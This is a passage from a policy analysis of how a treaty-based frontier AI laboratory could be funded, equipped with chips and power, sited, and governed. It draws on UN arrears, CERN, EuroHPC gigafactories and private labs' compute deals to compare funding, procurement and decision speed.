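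An exclusive laboratory, with no lawful competitor, could more easily use its own slow but secure tools and make every recruit wait eight months for vetting. Forethought also expects a monopoly to make model weights easier to secure.

Rejecting a candidate would be riskier for an exclusive laboratory, however, because a researcher who failed vetting could not lawfully do the same work for a company. If the laboratory turned away many Chinese-born researchers because it could not check their backgrounds, some might take their knowledge to a country outside the treaty.

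## Member-state contributions and arrears

Private labs get their money from investors and customers, while a treaty body gets most of its money from governments, which sometimes pay late or not at all. Late or missing contributions could make it hard for an intergovernmental laboratory to keep paying its staff.

### How the money reaches a treaty body

An assessed contribution works like a membership fee. When a country joins an organization, it accepts a legal duty to pay, as the Congressional Research Service's *United Nations Issues* (2025) explains. Voluntary contributions are up to each government. Members can also give equipment instead of cash, as they do at ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in France.

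The UN General Assembly sets each country's share of the regular budget every three years, according to its ability to pay. The United States owes 22 percent, China 20 percent and Japan 6.9 percent. Peacekeeping has a separate budget, of which the United States owes 26.15 percent. Congress has capped American peacekeeping payments at 25 percent since 1994, so American arrears grow even in years when the United States pays everything Congress allows.

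Member states are obliged to pay their dues, but the money still has to get through their national budgets. In the United States, the president requests it, Congress votes a lump sum for many organizations, and the executive branch largely decides how much each one gets and when. Congress can also cancel money it has already voted. In July 2025 it took back $201.8 million meant for assessed dues, $361.2 million meant for peacekeeping and $436.9 million in voluntary contributions. The last of these cuts emptied the main voluntary account for that year, so a joint laboratory would be unwise to rely on voluntary money. Even a willing government may pay late. The American fiscal year starts in October, nine months into the UN's, and since the 1980s the United States has paid some of its dues a year late.

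The European laboratory that Juijn and colleagues propose would have steadier funding. As a Joint Undertaking, it would draw on the EU budget, whose spending ceilings member states set for seven years at a time, although national governments often have to match part of the money. It would also accept private co-funding after rigorous screening.

### The UN's cash crisis

The United States owed the UN $4.26 billion on September 30, 2026, according to Legis1's *US Arrears to the UN Reach $4.26 Billion Amid Funding Cuts* (2026). This was $1.31 billion for the regular budget and $2.95 billion for peacekeeping. It had paid $827 million earlier that month. The New Indian Express' *India voices concern over UN's liquidity situation in 2026* (2026) reports that in October all members together owed $1.46 billion for the regular budget, down from $1.87 billion a year before. They owed another $4.1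 billion for peacekeeping, according to Bhardwaj's *India flags UN financial crisis as budget arrears hit $1.46 billion* (2026). By these figures, the United States owed about nine tenths of the regular-budget debt and seven tenths of the peacekeeping debt.

China, the other large debtor, owed about $430 million in early July, when only 119 of the 193 members had paid for the year, according to The Hitavada's *‘UN risks going broke by Aug end’* (2026). China has since paid its regular dues in full.

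Navarro (2026), in *The UN Cut 2,900 Jobs*, describes how the UN coped with its cash shortage. In the autumn of 2025 it emptied its $250 million reserve, the Working Capital Fund, to meet the September payroll. It then borrowed $226.9 million from a special account and $130 million from the accounts of closed international tribunals, and still nearly ran out of cash in December. On January 1 it abolished about 2,900 posts. The regular budget for 2026 is $3.45 billion, about 7 percent less than the year before. The secretary-general also told peacekeeping missions to spend 15 percent less and send home a quarter of their soldiers and police. Navarro, a financial controller, also lists hiring freezes and deferred programs.

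Smaller budgets reduce what member states owe but don't ensure that they pay. In July the UN's controller, Chandramouli Ramanathan, said that the regular budget had no cash beyond August, according to Xinhua's *UN reform of budget rule is not a fix* (2026).

A 75-year-old accounting rule made the shortage worse. When the UN spent less than its budget, it had to credit the difference toward its members' next bills. The rule applied even when the UN had underspent only because members hadn't paid, so it was returning money it had never received, some of it to the countries that owed it. On June 30, 2026, the General Assembly suspended this practice for a four-year trial. Ramanathan compared the reform to getting a leaking boat to the coast for repairs. Without it, he said, the UN would have had to give up $420 million of its regular budget in January 2027.

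Arrears also give the debtor leverage. In April 2026 the Trump administration reportedly offered to pay a "significant" part of its debt that year if the UN changed its pension system and cut more senior posts, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The United States and United Nations Reform* (2026). The administration has also said it wants to lower UN staff pay. A laboratory that paid researchers $1.5 million a year would be an easy target for such demands. A large contributor could also withhold money to speed up or block a model's release.

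A country can lose its vote in the General Assembly once it owes as much as its dues for the previous two years. This is the main penalty for not paying, and it is weak because a member can stay under the limit by paying part of what it owes. At 2026 rates, two years of American dues for both budgets come to roughly $4.2 billion, and the United States is close to that limit after years of underpayment.

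### When a large member does not pay

Suppose a joint laboratory has a budget of $24 billion a year, about twice that of the European proposal, and spends $2 billion a month. If one member pays none of its 22 percent share, or $5.28 billion, and the others pay in full on January 1, the laboratory has $18.72 billion. That lasts 9.36 months, until the second week of October.

A reserve equal to the same share of the budget as the UN's would hold $1.74 billion and last another 26 days. A reserve or loan of $5.28 billion would carry the laboratory to the end of the year. The table shows how long the money would last if the member paid nothing for two years in a row.

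| Arrangement | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| No reserve | 9.4 months | 9.4 months |
| Reserve of $1.74 billion | 10.2 months | 9.4 months |
| Reserve of $5.28 billion | 12 months | 9.4 months |
| Loan of $5.28 billion, repaid from the second year's contributions | 12 months | 6.7 months |
| No reserve, with the UN's old rule on unspent money | 9.4 months | 7.3 months |

Under the old UN rule, the laboratory would count the $5.28 billion it could not spend in the first year as a saving and credit it to every member. The members that pay would then owe only $14.6 billion for the second year.

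Reserves and credit lines work well when members pay late. If the missing $5.28 billion arrived at the end of December, borrowing to cover it until then at 5 percent interest would cost only about $30 million. If a member never pays, a reserve can cover the shortfall once, and a loan moves it into the following year.

The laboratory's managers would find it hard to tell whether a member state that hadn't paid was late or would never pay. If they knew in January that the money wasn't coming, they could cut spending by 22 percent and keep working all year. If they waited until July 1, they would have $6.72 billion left for the remaining six months and would have to cut spending by 44 percent. They could not easily cancel contracts for chips and electricity, so most of the cuts would fall on hiring and new experiments.

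A competing laboratory that stopped work for more than two months every year would lose touch with the frontier for that reason alone. An exclusive laboratory would have no lawful rival to overtake it, but it would still have to guard its models while short of cash. The member in arrears would also have more leverage, because withholding its money could stop all lawful frontier research in the world.

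### CERN's smaller bills

CERN has had no comparable crisis. Its budget is somewhat over a billion Swiss francs a year, very roughly $1.5 billion. Members pay according to national income. Germany, the largest contributor, pays about a fifth, which is close to the US share of the UN's regular budget. The CERN Council approves a budget each year but works from a rolling five-year plan, so governments know well in advance what they will owe.

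Chatham House thinks CERN is better protected from political pressure than even a national laboratory could be, because its founding convention provides for direct contributions from governments and gives it the privileges and immunities of an intergovernmental organization. The size of the contributions probably matters too. A German finance minister can pay a fifth of CERN's budget, around $300 million a year, without much argument, but a fifth of a $24 billion budget would be $4.8 billion.

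CERN has lost contributors and carried on. Yugoslavia left in 1961 and Spain in 1969, though Spain rejoined in 1983. Russia was never a member, but it was an observer until the Council suspended its status in March 2022, and it helped pay for the Large Hadron Collider's experiments and upgrade. When CERN ended its cooperation with Russia in late 2024, it had to find roughly 40 million francs, a few percent of its annual budget, for upgrade parts that Russia would have supplied. None of these departures shows how CERN would cope with losing a fifth of its income.

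In 1996 Germany, still paying for reunification, asked to reduce its contribution to CERN, although the members had approved the Large Hadron Collider only in December 1994. Other governments then wanted reductions too. The CERN Council agreed to build the collider in one stage instead of two, but cut everyone's contributions by roughly 8 percent. CERN later borrowed money to finish it, including €300 million from the European Investment Bank. If one member of a joint AI laboratory got a discount, the others would probably ask for one too, because their governments would have to explain to their parliaments why they were still paying in full.

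CERN also has trouble raising sums as large as those frontier AI requires. It wants to build a larger collider for about $19 billion, but the funding is not settled, according to *Can CERN’s $19bn effort to rewrite physics survive a fracturing world?* (Feresin, 2026). The laboratory in the example would spend that much in less than ten months.

### What investors can provide

Companies raise such sums much faster. OpenAI agreed to a $40 billion funding round in 2025, and Anthropic sold about $81 billion of shares when it listed in November 2026, the Associated Press reported. The table shows how many months these sums and the public budgets would last at the example laboratory's spending rate of $2 billion a month.

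| Source of money | Amount | Months of spending |
|---|---|---|
| CERN, one year | About $1.5 billion | Less than 1 |
| UN regular budget, 2026 | $3.45 billion | 1.7 |
| UN peacekeeping budget, 2026–27 | $5.1 billion | 2.6 |
| Proposed European laboratory, three years | €30–35 billion (about $35–40 billion) | 17–20 |
| OpenAI's 2025 funding round | $40 billion | 20 |
| Anthropic's stock-market listing | About $81 billion | 41 |

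Anthropic thus raised about twice as much in one listing as the European laboratory would get in three years. This comparison slightly overstates the companies' advantage, because a listing happens once and contributions come every year. Investors can also lose confidence, while a treaty at least obliges governments to keep paying. Governments could afford a frontier laboratory, since $24 billion a year is small next to the budgets of the United States and its main allies, but they have difficulty committing the money for several years and then paying it.

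### Paying in advance

The simplest remedy is for members to pay several years' contributions when the treaty takes effect. Three years of the example budget would come to $72 billion, of which the member with a 22 percent share would owe $15.8 billion. The cash has to reach the laboratory's own account. A promise of future money, or even a parliament's vote for it, is much less secure, since Congress has canceled funds it had already approved.

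To fund the advance, each parliament would have to approve a very large sum at once and give up its most effective means of control. If the laboratory performed badly in its first year, members could still vote on its governing board, but they could not threaten to withhold money. The advance may also be too small. A laboratory with $72 billion would have to ask its members for more money long before it could pay for the $1 trillion training run that Forethought projects.

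A more modest version would have members pay each contribution a year before the laboratory spends it. Founding governments would have to pay two years' contributions in the first year or so. After that, if a member missed a payment, the laboratory would have twelve months to cut spending or find another funder.

### Guarantees and loans

Development banks need much less cash from their members. A country that joins the World Bank pays in only a small part of the capital it subscribes and promises the rest if the bank needs it to repay its lenders. This promise, known as callable capital, lets the bank borrow cheaply. The World Bank's main lending arm has never had to call on it, because its borrowers repay their loans with interest.

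A laboratory would spend the money on chips, electricity and salaries, and might earn nothing for years. Suppose its members subscribed $100 billion, paying $10 billion in cash and guaranteeing the rest. The cash would last five months, and borrowing against the guarantee would fund another 45, ignoring interest. If the laboratory still had no income by then, its lenders would ask the member governments to repay the full $90 billion.

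Callable capital would postpone the bill by about four years. The member with a 22 percent share would pay $2.2 billion at first and remain liable for $19.8 billion, which its finance ministry would have to treat as a probable cost. Refusing to pay would also be harder for governments, because it would mean defaulting on bondholders instead of owing dues to an international organization. However, some governments might need another vote in parliament before they could pay, so the strength of the guarantee would depend on national law.

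A laboratory could also borrow against its future contributions, as CERN did. Lenders would want to see a record of reliable payments by members, which a new organization wouldn't have. They would also want repayment sooner than CERN's lenders did, because chips go out of date much faster than a particle accelerator. The EU borrowed on a larger scale for its pandemic recovery fund, but all 27 member states first had to approve higher limits on what they could owe the EU budget, which took about five months. They were responding to an emergency, and might take longer to approve borrowing for a research laboratory.

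### Selling shares

Forethought's project would raise money more like a company, with members buying equity and receiving a share of any profit. The United States would hold 52 percent, and the other founders would hold 15 percent between them. Another 10 percent would go to countries that follow the project's rules, half of it divided equally and half by population. Other governments, companies and individuals could buy the remaining 23 percent in stages, to help pay for successive training runs.

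The plan depends on a single government far more than the UN does. The rule-following countries would get 10 percent of the shares without paying, so the investors holding the other 90 percent would have to cover the whole cost. On a budget of $24 billion, the United States would pay about $13.9 billion a year. If it paid nothing, and investors had bought all the remaining shares, the money would last about five months.

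Equity offers a better penalty for missed contributions than the UN has. Suppose members had already invested $100 billion and the project issued another $100 billion of shares at the same price. If the United States bought none of them, its stake would drop from 52 to 26 percent, and it would immediately lose its majority. Forethought's draft treaty gives the founders fixed percentages, so it would need a clause allowing this dilution, and Washington might well refuse to sign a treaty that included one.

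The draft covers buying shares but not reselling them. If owners could resell their shares, the project would probably find more buyers, since investors prefer shares they can sell. It could also give shares to its staff, bringing their compensation closer to what private labs pay. But governments would have to accept profit-seeking private owners, even if those owners could not vote. Investors would also want regular updates on the project's models and prospects, and the security rules would keep much of that information secret.

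### Selling access

The laboratory could sell the use of its models, as private labs do. To replace the contribution of the member that pays 22 percent, it would have to earn $5.28 billion a year after paying for the computers that serve its customers. It could not earn anything this way until it had a model worth buying, so governments would have to pay for the first years.

A competing laboratory would have to win customers from companies with better-known and probably better models. An exclusive laboratory could charge much more, because nobody else could lawfully develop an equivalent. But the price would be limited under Forethought's plan, which would give countries that follow the rules cheap access as a reward for not building their own models. MAGIC could hardly count on sales, because it would stop work whenever it could not prove a design safe.

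Income from sales would still depend on governments. In Forethought's plan, for example, deploying a model requires a two-thirds vote. If the laboratory needed the revenue to pay its staff, members voting on whether a model was safe to release would know that they would have to make up the lost income if they refused.

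## Getting chips, data centers and power

Even a laboratory with several years of funding already secured could not simply buy a frontier cluster, because memory, finished AI chips and grid connections are all scarce in late 2026, and private labs have reserved computing capacity years ahead.

### From order to working cluster

A buyer has to obtain the equipment and prepare a site at the same time. A designer such as Nvidia sends its chip designs to TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all advanced AI chips. Each processor needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that supply data fast enough that it doesn't sit idle. TSMC joins the processor and its memory into one unit, a step called advanced packaging, and other companies build the units into racks. When chips are scarce, the designer decides whose orders to fill first. A customer with a large standing order and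 a building ready for the racks has a stronger case for priority than a new organization with neither.

The site needs planning permission, heavy-duty cooling and a grid connection, usually with its own substation. The last stage, commissioning, can be short. When the racks arrive, engineers wire up the network, test the power and cooling, and replace faulty parts.

The slowest step determines when the cluster opens. Suppose the chips take 18 months, the building a year and the grid connection four years. Getting the chips a year earlier would not open the cluster any sooner, because the laboratory could not switch them on until the grid connection was ready.

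The Centre for Future Generations' plan calls for 200,000 GB200 units. A rack holds 36 of these units and draws roughly 125 kilowatts, so the laboratory would need about 5,600 racks and 700 megawatts, before cooling. *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, by Reddel and Pataki, proposes dividing the units among at most five campuses with fast connections between them, which would average at least 140 megawatts per campus. Reddel and Pataki also warn that late infrastructure is a chronic problem in the EU.

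### The queues in late 2026

According to *2027 memory capacity reportedly sold out as buyers quietly lock in supply* (Han, 2026), memory makers had allocated much of their 2027 output by August. A laboratory founded today would therefore compete mainly for memory made in 2028. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) also takes three to four times as many silicon wafers as ordinary memory, so makers have to give up a lot of other production to supply more of it. The research firm TrendForce expects the average price of HBM to rise from $1.67 to $3.70 per gigabit in 2027 (Sean, 2026, *TrendForce sees HBM prices up 122% in 2027 as wafers run short*).

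The lab could afford the price rise alone. The 288 gigabytes (2,304 gigabits) of HBM in a recent Nvidia chip would cost about $8,500 at the new average price instead of $3,800. Across 400,000 such chips, the number in 200,000 GB200 units, the increase is about $1.9 billion, or roughly 7 percent of what Juijn and colleagues budgeted for chips, networking and buildings. The lab would have a harder time getting the memory at all if other customers have already reserved it.

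The head of Team Group, a Taiwanese memory company, expects the worst of the memory shortage to last until mid-2027 and doubts that supply will catch up before late 2028 (Herbst, 2026, *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad*). He has reason to encourage customers to order early, but Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, also thinks 2027 could be worse than 2026 (Fan, 2026, *Intel CEO warns of 2027 memory crunch and tighter CPU supply*). TSMC's packaging and most advanced production lines were still so busy in July that even Nvidia faced shortages (Chen, 2026, *TSMC's AI bottleneck spills demand across the semiconductor supply chain*).

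Waits for power vary more by location. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that building a new transmission line takes four to eight years in advanced economies, and that waits for transformers and cables had doubled in three years. Some companies avoid the grid by installing gas turbines beside the data center, but buyers of large turbines also face waits of several years. A laboratory free to locate anywhere could look for spare capacity, such as the grid connection of a closed power station.

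### What the companies have reserved

Anthropic has $637 billion of computing commitments, according to *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026). *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gives a lower total and adds that the company plans to set up its own data centers. The two totals probably count different contracts. A laboratory with a budget of $24 billion a year would need more than two decades to spend either amount.

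Only part of this is firm. According to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026), Anthropic must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion whether or not it uses the capacity, but only as they deliver it. Another $213.8 billion is conditional or can be canceled, in some cases because a supplier still needs financing, buildings or approvals. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), an investment newsletter's reading of the filing, puts the part due by the end of September 2027 at only $4.3 billion. Even a company with more than $130 billion in cash and similar assets has to wait for new capacity.

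In the meantime, Anthropic rents computing capacity from SpaceX, which took over Elon Musk's xAI in early 2026. Fried reports that the payments could reach $3.1 billion a month and total up to $120.5 billion through 2029.

The cloud companies that own most of the large clusters spend on a similar scale. In February 2026 Amazon forecast about $200 billion of capital spending for the year, and Alphabet forecast $175–185 billion. Together with Microsoft and Meta, they planned to spend roughly $650 billion, most of it on data centers and the equipment inside them.

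Some companies also build very fast. xAI set the best-known record in Memphis, where it built a data center with 100,000 chips in 122 days and doubled the number of chips in another 92. Nvidia said that 19 days passed between the arrival of the first rack and the start of training. But xAI started with an empty factory instead of bare land, and it relied on portable gas turbines. It ran them for about a year before the county issued an air-pollution permit, arguing that temporary turbines didn't need one. In October 2025, Amazon opened a cluster of nearly 500,000 of its own chips in Indiana, less than a year after announcing it, though construction had started before the announcement. A typical large site takes one to two years to build once it has power.

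### The European record

JUPITER, in the German town of Jülich, is Europe's fastest supercomputer and a fair example of what a joint public body can build. EuroHPC started looking for host sites in December 2021 and chose Jülich in June 2022, according to the European Commission. It opened the tender in January 2023 and signed a contract that October, with a budget of €273 million (EuroHPC JU, *Procurement contract for JUPITER, the first European exascale supercomputer, is signed*, 2023). Construction began that December. Chancellor Friedrich Merz inaugurated the machine, which has about 24,000 Nvidia chips, in September 2025 (EuroHPC JU, *JUPITER*, 2025).

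The whole process took 45 months, nearly half of which passed before anyone signed the contract. The opening date also slipped. When EuroHPC and Jülich signed the hosting agreement in December 2022, the machine was due to be running in 2023, according to the European Commission's *Hosting agreement signed for Europe’s first exascale Supercomputer* (2022). By October 2023 the planned launch had moved to 2024, according to Forschungszentrum Jülich's *Europe’s Exascale Supercomputer in Its Starting Blocks* (2023). JUPITER reached its target speed of a billion billion calculations per second only in November 2025, according to a timeline in RIKEN's *FugakuNEXT 11th ApplicationSeminar* (2025). Even so, insideHPC's *Ceremony Marks Launch of the Exascale Supercomputer JUPITER* (2025) calls the construction time a record.

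The EU's AI gigafactories are a larger test. Hoos and Irgens recall that Commission President Ursula von der Leyen launched the idea of a "CERN of AI" in Paris in February 2025, and that the Commission later described the gigafactories as akin to one. The table compares the gigafactories' timetable with JUPITER's.

| Step | JUPITER | AI gigafactories |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Search for hosts, December 2021 | Announcement, February 2025 |
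| Call for tenders | January 2023 | July 2026 |
| Bids due | 2023 | December 2026 (large sites), February 2027 (medium sites) |
| Award or contract | October 2023 | Expected early 2027 |
| Operation | September 2025 | Expected mid-2028 |

The mid-2028 date, from Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026), applies only to a first phase. The full sites depend on the next EU budget, which starts in 2028, and their builders would then have up to 12 more months to finish.

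EuroHPC compares sites with different chips by converting the chips into equivalents of the H100, Nvidia's leading chip of 2023. EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) rates each chip in a GB200 rack at 3.44 H100s and each chip in Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin racks at 7.26.

| Cluster or plan | Size in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| JUPITER | About 24,000 |
| xAI's Memphis cluster after 122 days, 2024 | 100,000 |
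| Seven gigafactories, first-phase minimum | 220,000 |
| Seven gigafactories, full minimum | 600,000 |
| The 200,000 GB200 units | About 1.4 million |

The units that the Centre for Future Generations wanted by 2026 would therefore have more than twice the minimum power of all seven gigafactories together. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* (Stan, 2026) overstates the requirement when it says that each site would hold at least 100,000 cutting-edge chips. A medium site needs only 75,000 H100-equivalents, and a large site could reach its minimum of 100,000 H100-equivalents with about 14,000 Vera Rubin chips. Consortia may build more than the minimum, but they won't get more EU money for it.

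The €30 billion headline figure is also not fully committed. The only firm EU commitment is about €1 billion, which member states are to match, according to Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026). Together, these contributions would total about $2.3 billion, or three weeks of Anthropic's SpaceX payments at their full rate. The EU's existing network of 19 smaller AI factories is a €2.6 billion investment, according to EuroHPC JU slides, or about one month of those payments.

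### Where public procurement loses time

EuroHPC could not issue the gigafactory call at first because the regulation that governs it did not properly cover such sites, as the European Commission explained when it proposed an amendment. The Commission made the proposal in July 2025, according to EUbusiness, and the Council adopted it in January 2026. TelcoTitans' *EC's AI Gigafactory timetable is already slipping* reports that the Commission had meant to open the call by the end of 2025. The plan also changed before the final call. Mobile Europe's *Fiddling while Rome burns* describes up to five sites, but the final call provides for seven. EuroHPC JU's *FAQs AI Gigafactories* lists two funding models for bidders to choose from, but the final call kept only one.

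Waiting for national funding causes further delay. Member states have to at least match the EU's contribution, and EuroHPC can't select a site unless the host government has made a firm commitment for the first phase. In November 2026 EuroHPC moved the deadline for medium sites from December 3 to February 4 so that governments could finish their budget procedures, according to its *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). The change also voided every bid and draft already in the system, including those for large sites, and bidders had to submit them again.

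Five to seven technical experts and three to six financial experts then assess each bid, which can run to 300 pages. The executive director ranks the bids, and the governing board chooses among them and later approves the contracts. This process protects public money from favoritism and bad projects, but it is slower than at a company, where the chief executive can order chips after a phone call.

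Delay also leaves a laboratory with slower chips. When JUPITER opened with chips of the H100's generation, Nvidia was already selling GB200 racks, which have more than three times the computing power per chip. A laboratory that commits to a chip two years before opening will keep having this problem. EuroHPC has partly solved it for the gigafactories by letting bidders choose the hardware and adjusting later prices for performance.

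The gigafactory call also requires bidders to show evidence of control over their land, the status of their permits and plans for the grid connection, with a schedule for slow deliveries such as transformers. The best-prepared consortia can therefore start building soon after the award. EuroHPC expects the selected sites to begin operating within 18 months (EuroHPC JU, *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call*, 2026), which would be reasonably quick even for a company.

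But a joint laboratory could not rely on the gigafactories for frontier training. Private consortia will own them, and the EU, which can fund at most 17 percent of the cost of the computing equipment, will get only a share of the computing time. If a public user needs a large block of chips at once for a training run, the consortium only has to provide them on a "best-efforts basis". A treaty could let the laboratory own its cluster and negotiate directly with chip suppliers under its own procurement rules. Member governments would still have to resist using those rules to win contracts for their own companies.

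### Powers that companies lack

Governments can move a laboratory up the queue for chips. Since 1950 the Defense Production Act has allowed American presidents to make companies fill priority orders before others. Washington could place such an order with Nvidia, which would have to deliver to the laboratory first and pass the priority on to its American suppliers. The order would not bind TSMC's factories in Taiwan or memory makers in South Korea. Nor would it create extra chips, so the companies that lost their place would have reason to fight it. Europe has so far used persuasion. The Commission signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to help gigafactory builders get hardware, according to CDE Almería's *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity*, but such letters are much weaker than paid orders.

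Governments could increase supply by guaranteeing to buy the output of factories that haven't been built yet. Memory makers hesitate to expand because today's shortage could become a glut, a risk that *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026) discusses. A guarantee would transfer that risk to taxpayers. Companies can make long commitments too, as Anthropic's contracts show, so governments' main advantage is that they can promise more money for longer. Since a new chip factory takes at least two years to build, a guarantee signed in 2027 would do little for a laboratory before 2029.

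Faster permits would help where paperwork is the obstacle. A government can shorten environmental reviews, offer land it owns, such as a former military base, and put the laboratory ahead of other customers waiting for a grid connection. These measures would not speed up the production of electrical transformers. Local opposition can also be harder for a government to handle than for a company, because voters can punish the government at elections.

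Export controls can both help and hurt a joint laboratory. They let the chip-making countries keep scarce hardware for the project and its members, but chips for a site outside the United States may need an American export license. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration announced limits on chip exports that would have applied to some EU members, including Poland, but not to France or Germany. The Trump administration withdrew the rule that May. A treaty would need to exempt the laboratory's sites from such policy changes.

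Which countries join determines how much of the supply chain these powers reach. The nine founding countries in Forethought's proposal include the Netherlands, where ASML builds the only machines that can print the most advanced chips, Germany, which supplies the mirrors and lasers for those machines, and the home countries of the three leading HBM makers, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. They do not include Taiwan, where TSMC does most of its advanced manufacturing and packaging. The founders would not directly control that production, but they could put pressure on TSMC, which depends on their machines and customers. Inviting Taiwan would be awkward because most governments do not recognize it as a state, although it belongs to the World Trade Organization as a "separate customs territory".

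### Renting or taking over existing clusters

An exclusive laboratory could get hardware much more easily, because the ban would leave companies with clusters they had meant to use for frontier training. The companies would still need many of the chips to serve customers with permitted models, but the laboratory could take over some of the rest within months.

A competing laboratory could also rent computing. Google supplies Anthropic with computing while selling rival models, so cloud companies will evidently serve competitors. But the laboratory would be bidding against the companies it was trying to match, and a lease can be insecure. Either Anthropic or SpaceX can end their two agreements with 90 days' notice, starting in January 2027 for one and March for the other (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026, *Anthropic and SpaceX*). Musk wrote that SpaceX had asked for the short term. A laboratory on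 such terms could lose its cluster in the middle of a training run. At $3.1 billion a month, the lease would cost about $37 billion a year, about 50% more than the $24 billion budget.

Under a ban, the laboratory could instead take over a company's contract. Anthropic might welcome transferring some of its minimum payment obligations to a laboratory that wanted the chips. Either the suppliers would have to agree or the member states would have to pass laws allowing the transfer. Most governments would owe compensation under their own constitutions if they seized clusters.

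Clusters are also not interchangeable. Google and Amazon use chips they designed themselves, and software written for Nvidia chips needs a lot of adaptation to run well on those. A laboratory that absorbed or contracted a company could keep that company's software and the chips it was written for, but one that assembled spare capacity from several owners might spend months making it work as a single system.

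### Where to put it and who can switch it off

Using existing clusters would put the laboratory mostly in the United States. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the country had about three quarters of the computing power of known AI supercomputers. Other members would depend on American courts, power companies and police for access to a machine they had helped to pay for. A treaty can make the site legally inviolable, as treaties do for embassies and international organizations, but it can't physically stop the host from sending in troops.

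Members could demand that some of the hardware be placed in their own countries. Joint projects tend to be spread out this way. EuroHPC, for example, expects to put the seven gigafactories in at least seven countries, and divides the EU money for each cross-border project among that project's sites, usually according to size. Spreading out the chips prevents one government from seizing them all. But it also requires more grid connections, guards and staff, and makes very large training runs harder to coordinate. New sites outside the United States would also face waits for chips and power that the laboratory could avoid by using existing clusters.

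Members would next dispute who could shut down the machines. Forethought's kill switches would protect members against a dangerous model or a takeover by the host, but would also let one government stop the work for unrelated reasons, such as a trade quarrel. At the SpaceX price, each idle day would waste about $100 million. The founders could instead let any member stop the machines for a few days and require a vote to keep them off longer. However, a member that feared a takeover might not trust the others to vote with it.

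The switch must also work against the government hosting the machines. If the switch only cut the power, the host could restore it. Researchers have proposed chips that stop working unless they regularly receive a coded license, and each license could require approval from several governments. Members would still have to trust that the host's engineers, with years of physical access to the chips, had not found a way around the license requirement.

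## How fast the laboratory could run experiments and decide

Once the laboratory has a working cluster, how fast its models improve depends on how soon researchers can test an idea and how many people must approve the test first.

### From idea to release

At a private lab, an iteration cycle begins with an idea, such as a new way to reward a model for writing correct code. A researcher writes the software, trains one small model with the change and another without it, and compares them. Many ideas fail at this point. Because some improvements disappear as models grow, the team repeats the successful tests at a larger scale, then puts the best ideas into the next large training run. The lab then tests the finished model for abilities and dangers and decides whether to release it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) points out that a failure at any step can hold up the whole process.

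Google's recent releases give a rough idea of the pace. *Google 7週連發4款模型 主管揭密靠AI自我迭代突破* (2026), an article from the Taiwanese news outlet 商傳媒, reports four launches in seven weeks, or one every 16 days on average: Gemini 4 Argon on September 30, Carbon on October 28, and Hydrogen and Neon in mid-November. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) counts about five weeks, starting from October 13, probably because Kavukcuoglu's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) described the model in September only as "rolling out soon".

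Google can release a model every 16 days even if each takes longer to develop, because all four models belong to one generation and different teams can prepare several at once. The forecasting firm FutureSearch notes that Google's parent company confirmed in July that it had begun the main training run for Gemini 4, so the run began at least two months before Google announced Argon. Small tests take much less time, and researchers run many in parallel. In August 2026 OpenAI recorded its highest number of experiments per active experimenter since it began counting in January 2025, though its compute had also grown a lot.

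### Who would decide what

A treaty body usually has a director who runs it, a council of government representatives who supervise the director, and member governments that keep some powers. The table shows how they might plausibly divide the decisions that affect speed.

| Decision | Private lab | Treaty laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Run a small test | Researcher or team leader | Researcher or team leader |
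| Move chips between projects | Head of research | Director |
| Start a large training run | Chief executive | Director if the approved plan covers it, otherwise the council |
| Release a model | Chief executive | Council |
| Increase the budget | Board and investors | Council, then national parliaments |
| Change the founding rules | Board and shareholders | Member governments |

Researchers run small tests every day, while a budget increase comes up perhaps once a year. A laboratory that kept its council out of the first two decisions could therefore experiment almost as fast as a company. To achieve this, Petropoulos and colleagues would let Programme Directors run their projects for years once members have approved the strategy.

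Forethought relies more on voting rules. Most decisions would need only a simple majority, which the United States would have by itself. A two-thirds majority would be needed to choose the contractor, deploy a model, release its weights, give a company the right to sell it, decide the principles it must follow, amend or enforce the treaty, and judge whether an outside country is obeying the rules.

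The two-thirds rule could be very hard or very easy to satisfy, depending on who buys the shares. The nine founders would hold 67 percent of the equity, so they would only just reach two thirds if they all agreed. If the eight smaller founders had equal stakes and one voted no, the others would have 65.1 percent and would need votes from other members. But companies, which cannot vote, may buy up to 23 percent of the equity. If they bought the full 23 percent and their shares were not counted, the United States alone would have 67.5 percent of the votes. Forethought's summary of the plan also requires two thirds of the founders to agree, which would prevent the United States from deciding alone, but the voting clause in its draft treaty omits that condition.

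Each member state has one vote on CERN's Council, which can settle most matters by simple majority but tries to get as close to unanimity as it can. This protects small members but also gives every hesitant government a chance to delay. Under MAGIC, the consortium would have to prove the design of a more powerful model safe before moving to it, even if members had voted for the move.

Infrequent council meetings can delay decisions more than the voting threshold does. CERN's Council usually meets about four times a year. If the laboratory's council did the same, a model finished on a random day would wait more than six weeks on average for the next meeting, and all four of Google's recent models could have arrived between two meetings. The founders could avoid this by keeping delegates permanently at the laboratory, as members of the UN Security Council do in New York. They could also adopt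 NATO's silence procedure, under which a proposal passes unless a member objects by a deadline. Delegates would still need instructions from their capitals, where few officials understand training runs. Members could also disagree, which has contributed to long delays at the fusion project ITER.

Forethought's plan could also involve governments in daily research through its rules on unlocking model weights and deploying models. Researchers need weights all the time because many experiments start from an existing model. If founders had to agree to unlock the weights for each experiment, work would nearly stop, so they would have to give standing permission for use inside the laboratory. The treaty would also have to define deployment, because private labs use new models internally, to write code and run experiments, before they sell them. If the definition included internal use, the laboratory's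 researchers would have to work with an older model until two thirds of the votes were in favor of deploying the new one.

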